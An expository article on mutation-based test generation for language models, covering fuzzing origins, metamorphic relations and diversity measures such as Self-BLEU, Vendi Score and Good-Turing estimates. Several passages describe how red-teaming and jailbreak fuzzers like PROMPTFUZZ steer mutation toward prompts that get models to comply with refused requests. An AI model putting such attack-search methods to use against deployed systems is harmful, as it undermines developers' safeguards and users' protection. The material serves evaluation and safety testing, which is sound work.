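# Diversity of test cases in mutation-based evaluation of language models

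## How mutation turns seed prompts into test cases

Mutation-based test generation makes new test inputs for a language model by altering existing ones. The starting input, or seed, may be an exam question, a request that the model ought to refuse, a reusable template or the description of a scenario. A mutation operator changes the seed, for example by swapping a word for a synonym, rewriting the whole sentence or joining two questions into one. The result is a mutant, and the model that receives it is the target model. Evaluators use the method to measure what models can do and for red-teaming, the search for inputs that make a model behave harmfully or against its rules. A computer can produce thousands of mutants in an afternoon, but the number of different tests among them is often much smaller.

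Evaluators who already have a benchmark, a published list of test inputs, may still want more inputs. The list is finite. SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, has 440 prompts for 44 categories of bad behaviour, an average of ten each. A benchmark can also end up in training data, because developers train models on web text, where benchmark questions circulate with their answers. A good score may therefore partly reflect recall. Benchmarks also usually put each request in only one wording. Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, point out that a model that behaves well on that wording may not behave well on another.

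Experts can write good tests by hand, but slowly. Yu, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *PROMPTFUZZ*, a study of attacks on applications that use language models, add that experts have to start again whenever the developer updates the model. Asking a language model for new questions is much faster, but the questions don't come with known answers, and a model given the same instruction a thousand times may return to the same few themes. When a test is mutated from a seed, the evaluator knows what changed and can often work out from that what the right response should be. However, mutants tend to stay close to their seeds.

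### Origins in software testing

The idea comes from fuzzing, the practice of testing a program with large numbers of automatically generated inputs. During a storm in 1988, noise on a dial-up line put stray characters into the commands of Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and crashed ordinary programs. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) then fed random characters to 88 utility programs across seven versions of the UNIX operating system, and crashed or hung roughly a quarter to a third of the programs on each version they tested in full. The study appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in December 1990, and the technique took its name from their character generator, fuzz. The generator made each input from scratch. Later tools instead mutated valid inputs, and coverage-guided fuzzers such as AFL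 (American Fuzzy Lop) also record which blocks of the program's code each input executes. If an input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer saves it as a new seed to mutate, as the textbook chapter *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025) explains.

Mutation-based generation changes the test inputs and leaves the target model as it is. Mutation testing is a different technique that uses some of the same terms, and it evaluates a test suite. An engineer runs an existing suite against mutants, which are copies of a program that each contain a small deliberate change, to see how many of the changes the suite detects. In *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (2024), Wang, Chen and colleagues had language models write the mutants.

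### The loop

A run begins with a pool of seeds and a rule for choosing among them. The simplest rule is to choose uniformly at random, as LEST does. Moshood and colleagues built this framework to check developers' claims about the safety of their models, and its pool starts with 97 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench.

The program then applies an operator. Some operators are ordinary code. LEST, for example, can replace a noun with a near-synonym or delete an adverb that a grammar parser has found. Others are instructions to a second language model. PROMPTFUZZ has five of these, which expand a prompt, shorten it, cross it with another, rephrase it or produce a similar one. Yu and colleagues chose this kind because a mutated prompt still has to make sense, and flipping random bits, as a software fuzzer can do to a file, would make a sentence meaningless.

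Mutation operators sometimes produce faulty mutants, so a validity filter checks each mutant before it is run. The filter in LEST rejects a mutant that is ungrammatical, reads much less naturally than its seed, has drifted in meaning, or is almost identical to its seed or immediate parent. It checks meaning by comparing embeddings, which are vectors that tend to lie close together when the texts they represent have similar meanings. Keeping the meaning the same can conflict with making the wording different, so the evaluator has to choose a threshold for each.

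Mutants that pass go to the target model, and what testers call an oracle decides whether the response is a failure. Miller's oracle counted a program as failing only if it crashed or hung. By that standard, as *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* remarks, a compiler that printed the Gettysburg Address in Latin would pass. Language models rarely fail so visibly. They return fluent text whether they are right or wrong, so the evaluator needs a known answer, a classifier, a second model acting as judge, or a person. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same model can respond differently to the same prompt, even under settings meant to remove randomness. One odd response may therefore be noise, and evaluators can repeat the test to check.

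A mutant may also go back into the pool, where the program can pick it and alter it again. Mutation depth is the number of operators applied in sequence to turn a seed into a mutant.

Designs differ in which mutants they add to the pool. LEST adds every mutant that passes the filter. The target models received the generator's output only after it had finished five 20-minute runs, so their responses could not influence which mutants it made. PROMPTFUZZ uses the responses as feedback. It first tries every seed and every operator equally, then spends most of its budget on those whose mutants succeeded, and adds successful mutants to the pool as it goes. Jailbreak fuzzers, which look for inputs that get a model to comply with requests its developers trained it to refuse, commonly use feedback in a similar way.

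Steering should find more failures for the same number of queries, but it makes the failure rate depend on how well the search worked against that particular model. Without steering, the rate measures how often the model fails on a particular mix of seeds and operators, and a second model can be given exactly the same test.

### One question and its mutants

One harmless seed is "Lena buys 4 boxes of 6 pencils and gives 5 pencils away. How many pencils does she have left?" The answer is 4 × 6 − 5 = 19. The table shows four kinds of operator applied to this seed.

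| Operator | Change to the question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | "crayons" replaces "pencils" throughout | 19 |
| Substitution | "7 boxes" replaces "4 boxes" | 37 |
| Insertion | "The boxes are blue." | 19 |
| Insertion | "Her brother then gives her 3 more pencils." | 22 |
| Paraphrase | "Lena bought 4 boxes, each holding 6 pencils, and 5 of the pencils went to friends. How many does she still have?" | 19 |
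| Combination | The question "How many days are there in three weeks?" follows the first | 19 and 21 |
| Combination | "Add the number of days in three weeks to the number of pencils left." | 40 |

The same mutation operator can preserve the answer to a seed prompt or change it. In an arithmetic problem, substituting a noun keeps the answer the same, but substituting a number changes it. An inserted sentence may add irrelevant detail or a new step in the calculation. Paraphrase should always preserve the answer, but if Lena buys 4 boxes of pencils and gives away 5 pencils, a careless paraphrase might have her give away 5 boxes. That mutant is grammatical and differs from a correct paraphrase by a single word, so a filter that compares embeddings could easily accept it.

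The evaluator relies here on a metamorphic relation, a known link between a change in the input and the expected change in the output. Zheng and colleagues define it as a condition that a set of related inputs *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ and the system's outputs *f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*ₙ) must jointly satisfy if the system is correct. Some of the inputs are source inputs, here the seed, and the others are follow-up inputs that the tester derives from them. For the crayons, the relation is *f*(*x*₂) = *f*(*x*₁). For the seven boxes, it is *f*(*x*₂) = *f*(*x*₁) + 18, since three more boxes hold 18 more pencils, and for the last row it is *f*(*x*₂) = *f*(*x*₁) + 21.

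None of these equations contains the number 19, so a tester can check them without knowing the right answer. The technique therefore suits tasks that have no single right answer. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a program labels film reviews as positive, neutral or negative, and changing "good" to "excellent" should not change the label. On a five-star scale, the same edit might correctly change the rating, so whether a relation holds depends on the task as well as the operator. Safety tests use the same logic. A model that refuses a harmful request should also refuse a rewording with the same intent, and LEST looks for pairs in which it does not.

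If two responses break the relation, at least one of them is wrong, but the check doesn't show which. Responses that satisfy the relation can still be wrong. For example, a model that answers 20 to the seed, the crayons, the blue boxes and the paraphrase is consistent even if 20 is incorrect. When the evaluator knows the answer to the seed, it makes sense to check the seed response against it and use the relation to work out the correct answer for the mutant.

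### How many tests is that?

If each of *k* operators gives one result for a given input, applying them in sequences of length *d* gives up to *k*^*d* paths from each seed. LEST has seven operators, so one seed has up to 49 paths at depth two, 343 at depth three and 16,807 at depth five. The 97 seeds together have up to 33,271 paths at depth three. The number of possible texts can be larger, because a synonym operator can usually substitute any of several words.

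Many of these paths produce the same text. Changing pencils to crayons and then painting the boxes blue gives the same text as painting them first. If order never mattered, the 343 paths of length three would produce at most 84 different texts. If repeating an operator also had no further effect, they would produce at most 63. Some operators also undo each other. LEST has one that turns "I" into "a person" and another that does the reverse, so a path that uses both can return to the text it started from.

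Even the number of different texts overstates the diversity of the test cases. If every operator preserves the answer, all 63 texts require the same calculation, 4 × 6 − 5. Together they test whether changes in wording cause the model to make mistakes, but only on that one calculation. The version with seven boxes has a new answer but is still the same kind of problem. The version in the last row of the table differs somewhat more, since it needs an extra fact and an extra step.

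Moshood and colleagues cut their mutants down to a set small enough to run. They kept a mutant only if its words differed by a minimum amount from those of its seed and of every other mutant of that seed they had kept. On a scale from 0 (the same words) to 1 (no words in common), a threshold of 0.20 left 11,081 prompts, and a threshold of 0.60 left 205. Neither figure is the true number of distinct tests, because two prompts can share few words and still probe the same weakness.

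Software engineers can tell more reliably whether two test cases expose the same fault. Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, found that several fuzz inputs often triggered the same bug, so they traced each failure to a specific line of code and combined the inputs that led there into one report. A language model's failures can't be traced to a line of code in this way, so measures of overlap in wording or meaning serve as a partial substitute. Even for programs, Wang and colleagues note, no general procedure can decide whether an altered version behaves the same as the original.

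### Where variety goes missing

Variety can be lost in the seeds, the operators, the filters and the selection. Seeds set the subject matter, so a pool of arithmetic problems about pencils will keep producing problems about pencils unless an operator brings in outside material. Rewording alone is unlikely to produce a problem about dates or distances if no seed covers them.

Mutation operators determine which aspects of a seed can change. Six of the seven operators in LEST reword the request but keep the people and things in it, and the seventh swaps one social group for another. This design is reasonable for a study of rewording, but it means the generator will seldom produce a new kind of request. Adding more synonym operators would raise *k* but would not widen the range of tests much.

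Filters remove bad mutants and some good ones. Requiring a minimum similarity in meaning discards the mutants least like the seed, which include broken prompts and possibly the most original valid ones. Moshood and colleagues exempted the group-swapping operator from this check because naming a different group can lower the similarity score even when the request is otherwise the same. Filtering for difference can also remove every mutant of a seed. The 205 prompts that survived the 0.60 threshold came from only 48 of the 97 seeds, so about half of the original requests had no mutants left in the set.

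Selection means choosing which prompts to mutate next and which to keep. A coverage-guided software fuzzer saves any input that reaches new code, whether or not it causes a crash, so it rewards novelty directly. PROMPTFUZZ instead ranks seeds by how often their mutants succeed, which makes sense when the aim is to find working attacks quickly. But the descendants of one early success can then crowd out the rest of the pool, and the number of successful attacks may keep rising long after the search has stopped finding new weaknesses.

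## How the variety of a test set is measured

Evaluators need to measure how much their tests differ as well as how many they have. Two prompts can differ in wording, meaning, attack method or the failure they expose, and a difference in one does not guarantee a difference in another. Two paraphrases of the same question differ only in wording. Two harmful requests on unrelated subjects, each presented as part of a story, differ in wording and meaning but use the same attack method. Two attack methods can also expose the same weakness in the target model.

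A program can estimate the variety of wording or meaning from the prompts alone. Counting the kinds of methods or failures requires a person or a classifier to label each case first.

### Overlap in wording

The usual measure of wording is Self-BLEU. It builds on BLEU, a score from machine translation that reflects how many of the short word sequences in a text also occur in a set of reference texts. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, give the formula for a set *V* of *n* texts as the average BLEU score of each text *t* when all the others serve as its references:

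Self-BLEU(*V*) = (1/*n*) Σ BLEU(*t*, *V* without *t*)

Identical prompts score 1 and prompts with no words in common score 0, so a lower score means more varied wording. Some researchers reverse the scale so that a higher score means more variety, as in *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study of red-teaming with a trained attack model.

Self-BLEU detects mutants that keep most of the seed's wording, but it doesn't measure whether the problem itself has changed. "Lena buys 4 boxes" and "Lena buys 7 boxes" overlap almost completely but lead to different answers. A thorough paraphrase requires the same calculation as the seed, even though the two share few words. A generator that only paraphrases can therefore get a good (low) Self-BLEU score without adding any new problems.

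### Distance in meaning

To compare meanings, evaluators turn each prompt into an embedding and compute the cosine similarity of each pair. This is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The mean pairwise distance is 1 minus the average similarity. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Be a Multitude to Itself*, use it to assess red-teaming prompts that a language model has evolved from 12 seeds. With **e**ᵢ as the embedding of prompt *i*, the formula is:

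*D*(*V*) = 1 − [2 / *n*(*n* − 1)] Σ cos(**e**ᵢ, **e**ⱼ), summed over all pairs *i* < *j*

Paraphrases add little to an embedding-based measure of variety, provided the embedding model places them close together. Closeness depends on the model. If its embeddings mainly reflect topic, two prompts about pencils will be close together even when one needs an extra step of reasoning.

Measures of variety in wording and in meaning can rank the same generators differently. Li and colleagues compared their method with two older ones that show a language model example attacks and ask for more. SAP, which adds a rationale to each example, had a Self-BLEU of 0.55 and a mean distance of 0.38. A version of FLIRT that chooses its examples by score had a Self-BLEU of 0.65 and a mean distance of 0.46. SAP's lower Self-BLEU means its prompts were more varied in wording, while FLIRT's higher mean distance means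 its prompts were more varied in meaning.

A related measure is the average distance of the mutants from their seeds. If **s**ᵢ is the embedding of the seed from which mutant *i* descends, it is:

*D*_seed = (1/*n*) Σ [1 − cos(**e**ᵢ, **s**ᵢ)]

A small distance between mutants and their seeds shows that the operators have barely changed anything, which helps when tuning them. But this distance doesn't measure how much the mutants differ from one another. A hundred identical mutants can all be far from their seed, and lightly editing a hundred unrelated seeds produces a varied set even though each mutant stays close to its seed.

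### An effective number of tests

Friedman and Dieng introduced a measure that is easier to interpret in *The Vendi Score* (2022). They adapted a common measure of diversity in ecology, the exponential of the entropy of the species in a sample. The Vendi Score needs only a function that gives the similarity of any two items, with 1 for an item compared with itself, whereas ecologists must first sort the animals into species.

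The evaluator puts the similarities of *n* prompts into an *n* × *n* matrix *K*, divides it by *n* and finds the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged.) The eigenvalues add up to 1, like the shares of different species, and the score is:

VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ), where a zero eigenvalue contributes nothing

The result runs from 1, when all the prompts are the same, to *n*, when no two have anything in common.

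Four prompts are enough to show how it works. Set A holds two copies of a question about pencils and two copies of a question about a train timetable. Suppose that the similarity is 1 within each pair and 0 across pairs. The matrix is then:

```
1  1  0  0
1  1  0  0
0  0  1  1
0  0  1  1
```

Multiplying this matrix by the vector (1, 1, 0, 0) gives (2, 2, 0, 0), so one eigenvalue is 2. The vector (0, 0, 1, 1) also has eigenvalue 2, and (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1) both have eigenvalue 0. Dividing the eigenvalues by 4 gives ½, ½, 0 and 0. The entropy is −(½ ln ½ + ½ ln ½) = ln 2, and the Vendi Score is exp(ln 2) = 2.

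Set B holds four close rewordings of the pencil question, with a similarity of 0.9 between every pair. Each row of the matrix adds up to 1 + 3 × 0.9 = 3.7, so (1, 1, 1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3.7. The other three eigenvalues are each 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Dividing all four by 4 gives 0.925 once and 0.025 three times. The entropy is 0.072 + 3 × 0.092 ≈ 0.349, and the score is exp(0.349) ≈ 1.42.

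In set A, four of the six pairs are at distance 1 and two are at distance 0, so the mean distance is 4/6 ≈ 0.67. In set B, every pair is at distance 0.10, so the mean is 0.10. The table also includes a set C, which has four different questions with a pairwise similarity of ⅓.

| Set | Prompts | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two unrelated questions, each twice | 0.67 | 2.00 |
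| B | Four close rewordings of one question | 0.10 | 1.42 |
| C | Four moderately different questions | 0.67 | 3.46 |

Both measures show that set B contains little more than one test. For set A, the mean distance of 0.67 correctly shows that a typical pair of prompts is far apart, but it doesn't show that half the prompts are redundant, since set C has the same mean distance and no duplicates. The Vendi Score distinguishes sets A and C, and its value of 2 for set A means that one copy of each question would be enough.

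The score still depends on the similarity function. Zhao and colleagues use the same formula with two such functions, one based on overlapping word sequences, which measures wording, and one based on embeddings, which measures meaning. They report both versions on a scale below 1, so their figures cannot be compared directly with those in the table.

Rewarding a generator for mean distance can fail to discourage repetition. Suppose an attack model repeats an odd prompt that is at distance 1 from the 999 other prompts it has written. The mean distance from the copy to the 1,000 earlier prompts is 0.999, so a reward based on the mean barely falls. The distance to the nearest earlier prompt is 0. Zhao and colleagues therefore rewarded distance from the 16 nearest earlier prompts. When they rewarded distance from all earlier prompts instead, the mean distance rose from 0.391 to 0.411, while variety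 of wording and both versions of the Vendi Score fell. The changes in the two embedding measures were no larger than the variation between training runs, so the experiment is weaker evidence than the arithmetic example.

### Categories and how evenly tests fill them

If the tests have labels, the simplest measure is the number of categories with at least one test. It shows directly which subjects, methods or failures are missing. However, a category with one test counts as much as a category with a thousand. Entropy takes the proportions into account. If a share *p*ᵢ of the tests falls into category *i*, then:

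*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

The Shannon entropy *H* of a test set with *S* categories is highest, at ln *S*, when every category has the same number of tests. Dividing *H* by ln *S* gives a measure of evenness from 0 to 1. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), which applies ecological statistics to software testing, gives an example with two categories, where a 50/50 split has an evenness of 1 and a 90/10 split has an evenness of 0.47. The exponential of *H* gives the effective number of categories, which is 2 for the 50/50 split and about 1.4 for the 90/10 split.

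The difference can be large. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a red-teaming system developed at Microsoft Research. In one run of 99 tests, the system tried each of 12 risk categories once, then aimed 58 of the remaining 87 tests at the two categories where the target model was weakest. The run covered all 12 categories, but even if it spread its tests as evenly as those figures allow, the effective number of categories was only about 7.4. That isn't a fault in a system meant to pursue weaknesses, but the coverage figure alone would mislead readers about where the tests were concentrated.

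Entropy over categories treats all categories as equally different, so two kinds of fraud are as far apart as fraud and self-harm. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) contrasts Vendi scores, which use only the similarities between items, with older ecological indices, which require the prevalence of each species and ignore how similar species are. The two approaches give the same result when items in the same category are identical and items in different categories have nothing in common, as in set A. Neither entropy nor a count of categories can detect a type of test missing from the list of categories, or repetition within a category.

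### Comparing sets of different sizes

Most of these figures change with the number of prompts. A thousand prompts in which every pair has a similarity of 0.9 have a Vendi Score of about 2.76, almost twice the 1.42 of set B, although they are no further apart. Self-BLEU makes a larger set look less varied, because each prompt has more reference texts and so more chances to share a phrase with one of them. The number of categories covered never falls as tests are added. Mean pairwise distance does not tend to rise or fall with the number of prompts, but it can vary a lot by chance in a small sample.

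This matters for red-teaming because two methods rarely find the same number of failures. A common remedy is to draw a random subset of *k* prompts from each set and compare those. A single draw may be unrepresentative, so Lee and colleagues define the score as an average over all subsets *W* of size *k*:

Self-BLEU⁽ᵏ⁾(*V*) = average of Self-BLEU(*W*) over all *W* ⊂ *V* with *k* texts

They estimate it from 100 random subsets. The same procedure works for the Vendi Score or the number of categories. The value of *k* must be the same for every method and can't exceed the size of the smallest set.

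The correction removes all effects of size, including any that matter to the evaluator. If one method finds 50 failures and another finds 5,000, a comparison at *k* = 50 shows which method's typical sample is more varied. A failure that occurs once among the 5,000 has only a 1% chance of appearing in a random subset of 50, so rare failures hardly affect the result. It makes sense to also report the full number of distinct failures and the number of queries.

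### The chance that the next test is new

An evaluator who is deciding whether to keep generating tests wants to know how likely the next one is to be of a new kind. By the mathematician I. J. Good's account, Alan Turing developed a way to estimate such chances while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. The Good-Turing estimate is:

*Û*(*n*) = *f*₁/*n*

The chance that the next test is of a new kind is roughly *f*₁/*n*, where *n* is the number of tests so far and *f*₁ is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once. If an evaluator sorts 200 tests by topic and three topics have occurred once, the chance that the next test has a new topic is roughly 3/200, or 1.5%. At that rate, a new topic would take about 67 more tests to appear, on average. Common kinds carry almost no information about what is missing, because any sample would include them. Kinds that occurred only once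 could easily have been missed, so if there are many of them, other kinds probably were missed.

Böhme applied this reasoning to software fuzzing. He treats each input as an animal and each behaviour of the program, such as the path an input takes through the code, as a species. If *f*₁ kinds have been seen once and *f*₂ kinds twice, a lower bound on the total number of kinds is approximately the number seen so far plus *f*₁²/(2*f*₂). With 12 topics seen, three of them once and two of them twice, the bound is 12 + 9/4, or about 14.

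In his main example, the fuzzer AFL ran for a week on the image-processing library libjpeg-turbo. It generated 973 million inputs and found 5,392 of an estimated 5,408 paths. The estimated share of paths found was 77.6% after 12 hours, 97.7% after a day and 99.7% after the week, so an engineer could reasonably have stopped after the first day. None of the inputs crashed the program. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that in such a case the Good-Turing estimate also gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error.

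The formula isn't specific to software, but it describes only the generator that produced the tests, so a new operator or set of seeds would need a new estimate. Böhme compares a fuzzer's restricted range to a net that can't trap animals smaller than its mesh. LEST mostly rewords its seeds, so its estimate for new topics could fall to nearly zero while whole areas of harmful behaviour remained untested.

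The estimate also assumes that the tests are drawn independently and that the chance of each kind stays the same. Under those conditions it works for any distribution. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) applies it to facts that occur once in training data and cites an error bound that shrinks roughly as 1/√*n*. For 200 tests the bound is about seven percentage points, which is loose compared with an estimate of 1.5%.

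An evolving pool breaks both assumptions, because mutants of the same parent resemble each other and every success changes what the program is likely to mutate next. AFL has the same problem. Ten minutes into the libjpeg-turbo run, a related formula predicted that the tests would have executed 71.7% of the program's statements after 15 minutes. The true figure was 83.3%, because AFL's sampling had adapted. Böhme nevertheless found fairly small errors across six programs and a combined 8.2 months of fuzzing, and the errors shrank as the runs went on. This result is less reassuring for a red-teaming run of a few thousand prompts, which may end while its pool is still changing quickly. An evaluator can avoid the problem by freezing the pool and the selection rule, drawing a fresh batch of tests from them, and applying the estimate to that batch alone.

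For most programs, a tool can record exactly which path an input took, but for language models someone has to decide what counts as a kind of prompt. The 200 tests give an estimate of 100% if every different text is its own kind, but may give 1.5% if the kinds are broad topics. Böhme also requires that the same input always belongs to the same kind. If prompts are grouped by the failure they cause, a target model that answers the same prompt differently on two occasions doesn't meet this condition.

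### How far the scores can be trusted

Researchers use diversity measures much more often than they check them. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews the checks so far. Tevet and Berant (2021) applied measures to texts whose diversity they had controlled, either by changing the randomness of a model's word choices or by asking crowd workers to write more or less varied sets. Su and colleagues cite that work as showing that measures of word overlap capture only surface variation.

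Other researchers have compared diversity scores with people's ratings. Such ratings are expensive, the quality of the writing can influence them, and people can judge only small sets, so there is little direct evidence on whether any score matches how people would judge thousands of mutants. A 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues used a language model's ratings instead, and Anthropic's test generator Bloom also has a model judge diversity. This scales better, but the results depend on the rating model and its instructions.

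Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures without using ratings. They built sequences of five datasets, each with 10,000 items, in which only one property changed. In some sequences, the number of categories rose from 10 to 50. In others, the items became less evenly spread across 50 categories, or the categories became less closely related. A good measure should rank the five datasets correctly by variety. The team ran the test on artificial vectors, whose structure they controlled exactly, and on texts from Wikipedia topics.

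Mean pairwise distance, the most widely used of the 21 measures, did worse than several alternatives on all three properties. Graph Entropy, which builds a graph from the embeddings and summarises its structure, did best overall. The measures performed worst at capturing how closely related the categories were, and they did worse on real text than on artificial vectors.

These results are a good reason not to rely on mean distance alone, but they do not show which measure is best for mutants. Wikipedia topics differ much more than 50 rewordings of one request do, so a measure that orders the topics correctly might fail on the rewordings. An evaluator can run a similar check on a small scale by adding known duplicates and known new tests to a set and seeing whether the score changes as it should.

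### Recording where each test came from

CART records the origin of each test, so evaluators don't have to guess it from similarity scores. One language model writes the tests, the target model responds, and a judge model scores the response. The system stores the result and uses it to choose what to test next. Tests may start from a bank of seeds, and each record gets one of four labels.

| Label | How the test came about |
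|---|---|
| Seed replay | The baseline sends the stored prompt unchanged |
| Seed adaptation | The model writes a test from a seed during a step that the system sets aside for using seeds |
| Seed expansion | The model uses a seed while following any other testing strategy |
| Self-generated | The model works without a seed, from the list of risks, the strategy and earlier results |

In the main experiments, one in every four tests was set aside for seeds. The labels are based on the recorded strategy and source, so they don't measure how much the text changed. An adaptation may differ more from its seed than an expansion does. Zhang and colleagues therefore separately report textual evidence of the link between seed and test.

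The labels can correct a false impression of where a test set comes from. Zhang and colleagues supplied one run with seeds from the AgentHarm, HarmBench and JailbreakBench benchmarks. Of the 41 tests recorded in that run, four were expansions of AgentHarm seeds and 37 were self-generated. Someone who knew only the configuration might have assumed that most of the tests were based on the benchmarks.

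A self-generated test may not be new, because the model that writes it may have seen benchmark questions in training or may repeat its own earlier ideas. CART prompts the model to vary features such as the setting, language and format, and gives it short descriptions of the 12 most recent tests and the five that scored highest for risk. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern can come back once it has dropped off this list. An evaluator still has to compare the texts to find out whether the 37 self-generated tests differ from the benchmarks or from each other.

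## Benchmark questions rewritten by rule

Mutants are easy to make and mark when the evaluator knows the right answer to a question or can recompute it after a change. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) uses this approach in CheckList, a tool for testing language software. The tester lists the abilities a model needs, such as handling negation, and writes tests for each. Some tests are simple sentences with a known label. Others rely on metamorphic relations, such as the rule that changing a name should not change the label. CheckList can also fill the slots of a template with every combination of words from prepared lists. The team found basic faults in commercial programs that label text as positive or negative. Google's program mislabelled 54.2% of sentences like "The food is not poor", and swapping one place name for another changed 20.8% of its predictions. *Explanation-Guided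 Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (Chen and Besenk, 2026) reports that names still cause problems in small models trained for a single task.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics word problems, into templates by replacing the names and numbers with variables. They then generated 50 versions of each question. Most of the 25 models they tested scored lower on the new versions. Gemma2-9b fell from 87.0% to 79.1%, while GPT-4o fell only from 95.0% to 94.9%. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. When the team added a clause that looked relevant but had no bearing on the answer, GPT-4o's score dropped to 63.1%. They suggested that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data. However, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in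 *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested 20 open-weight models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. They also found that the new versions contain larger whole numbers than GSM8K does, so harder arithmetic may explain part of the drop.

### Twenty thousand questions from one template

The pencil question makes a simple template: "*N* buys *a* boxes of *b* pencils and gives *c* pencils away. How many pencils does *N* have left?" With 20 names for *N* and ten values each for *a*, *b* and *c*, the number of different questions is:

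20 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 20,000

If *a* runs from 3 to 12, *b* from 4 to 13 and *c* from 1 to 10, nobody gives away more pencils than they have, and a program can compute every answer as *ab* − *c*. Most templates need conditions like this. Mirzadeh and colleagues often had to require that one number divide another so that the answer would be a whole number.

All 20,000 questions require the same procedure, multiplying and then subtracting. They contain only 1,000 distinct calculations, each repeated 20 times with different names. If the evaluator counts kinds of test by solution procedure, there is one kind, and the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next question is of a new kind is 0.

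Such a set can still test stability. A model that knows the procedure should get every version right, so a mixture of right and wrong answers shows that the name or the particular numbers matter to it. The GSM-Symbolic results allow a rough estimate of how much. Each of the 50 sets contained one version of all 100 questions, and Gemma2-9b's scores on them had a mean of 79.1% and a standard deviation of 2.99 points. If its success had nothing to do with which template a question came from, the variance would be about 100 × 0.791 × 0.209 = 16.5. If it always passed or always failed a given template, the variance would be 0. The actual variance was 2.99² = 8.9, so the correlation between two versions of the same question is roughly:

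ρ = 1 − 8.9/16.5 ≈ 0.46

A standard formula from survey sampling then gives the number of unrelated questions that would carry as much information about the model's overall accuracy. For *N* questions with *m* from each template, it is:

*N*_eff = *N* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ] = 5,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.46) ≈ 210

By this estimate, the 5,000 questions measure Gemma2-9b's general accuracy about as precisely as 210 unrelated questions would. Adding more versions of the same 100 questions would hardly help, because the equivalent number of unrelated questions can never exceed 100/0.46, or about 217.

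The original questions are a small sample too. A score of 87 out of 100 has a standard error of about 3.4 points, but the significance test in *GSM-Symbolic* treated the score on the original questions as exact. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in ICLR Blogposts, used the study as a worked example of weak statistics. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in an appendix that their results are not significant under the two-sample test these critics prefer.

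Templates can also reveal memorisation. A model that has only stored the answer 19 for Lena's pencils will get the question wrong when she buys 7 boxes. However, a lower score on the mutants doesn't prove memorisation, because the mutants may be harder. The larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic suggest this. Mutants may also be easier. In *A2RBench* (2026), a benchmark of abstract reasoning puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 23.1% of the seed tasks and 31.5% of the versions derived from them. New numbers also don't detect a memorised procedure. A model that has learned to multiply and subtract whenever a question mentions boxes and a gift will pass all 20,000 tests.

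A template with a variable that controls the length of the problem can show the length at which a model starts to fail. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) uses tasks of this kind that are easy but tedious for people. The leading models of the time failed them when the variables were set high enough.

A template can't test breadth of skill. A perfect score on the pencil template doesn't show whether a model can handle fractions, dates or percentages. Ribeiro and colleagues ran a small experiment that separates breadth from the number of test cases. They gave 18 people two hours each to look for faults in a model that detects duplicate questions.

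| Help given | Abilities tested | Cases per test | Serious faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| List of abilities | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| List of abilities and templates | 7.8 | 198 | 6.2 |

The list of abilities more than doubled the number of serious faults people found. Templates then multiplied the cases per test by about 40 but added less than one fault on average, a difference that could easily be chance with six people per group. Variety within a test still mattered somewhat. The team noticed that people without templates often chose the right ability to test, such as negation, but missed a fault because their examples were too similar.

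### Seven kinds of change to 100 problems

An evaluator can get more variety from the same seeds by using very different operators. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, August 2026) uses a language model to make seven kinds of changes to the 100 original questions behind GSM-Symbolic. Six keep the answer the same: paraphrasing the question, adding spelling errors, changing the layout, inserting irrelevant sentences, padding the question with background detail, and appending instructions that conflict with the task. The seventh makes the question unanswerable, so the correct response is to refuse or point out the problem.

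Each family has five severity levels, which gives 100 × 7 × 5 = 3,500 combinations of seed, family and level. The generator made several attempts at many of them and produced 5,673 candidates, of which 4,473 (78.9%) passed the validity gates.

The gates differ by family. A structural gate checks that the quantities needed for the answer are still there. For paraphrases, spelling errors and both kinds of added text, a language model also checks that the new text entails the original, meaning that the original must be true if the new text is. A judge model then confirms that a paraphrase has kept the content, or that an inserted sentence is irrelevant. Layout changes keep every word, so they need only the structural gate. For conflicting instructions, the judge is the only check on meaning. A separate judge confirms that the unanswerable questions have no answer.

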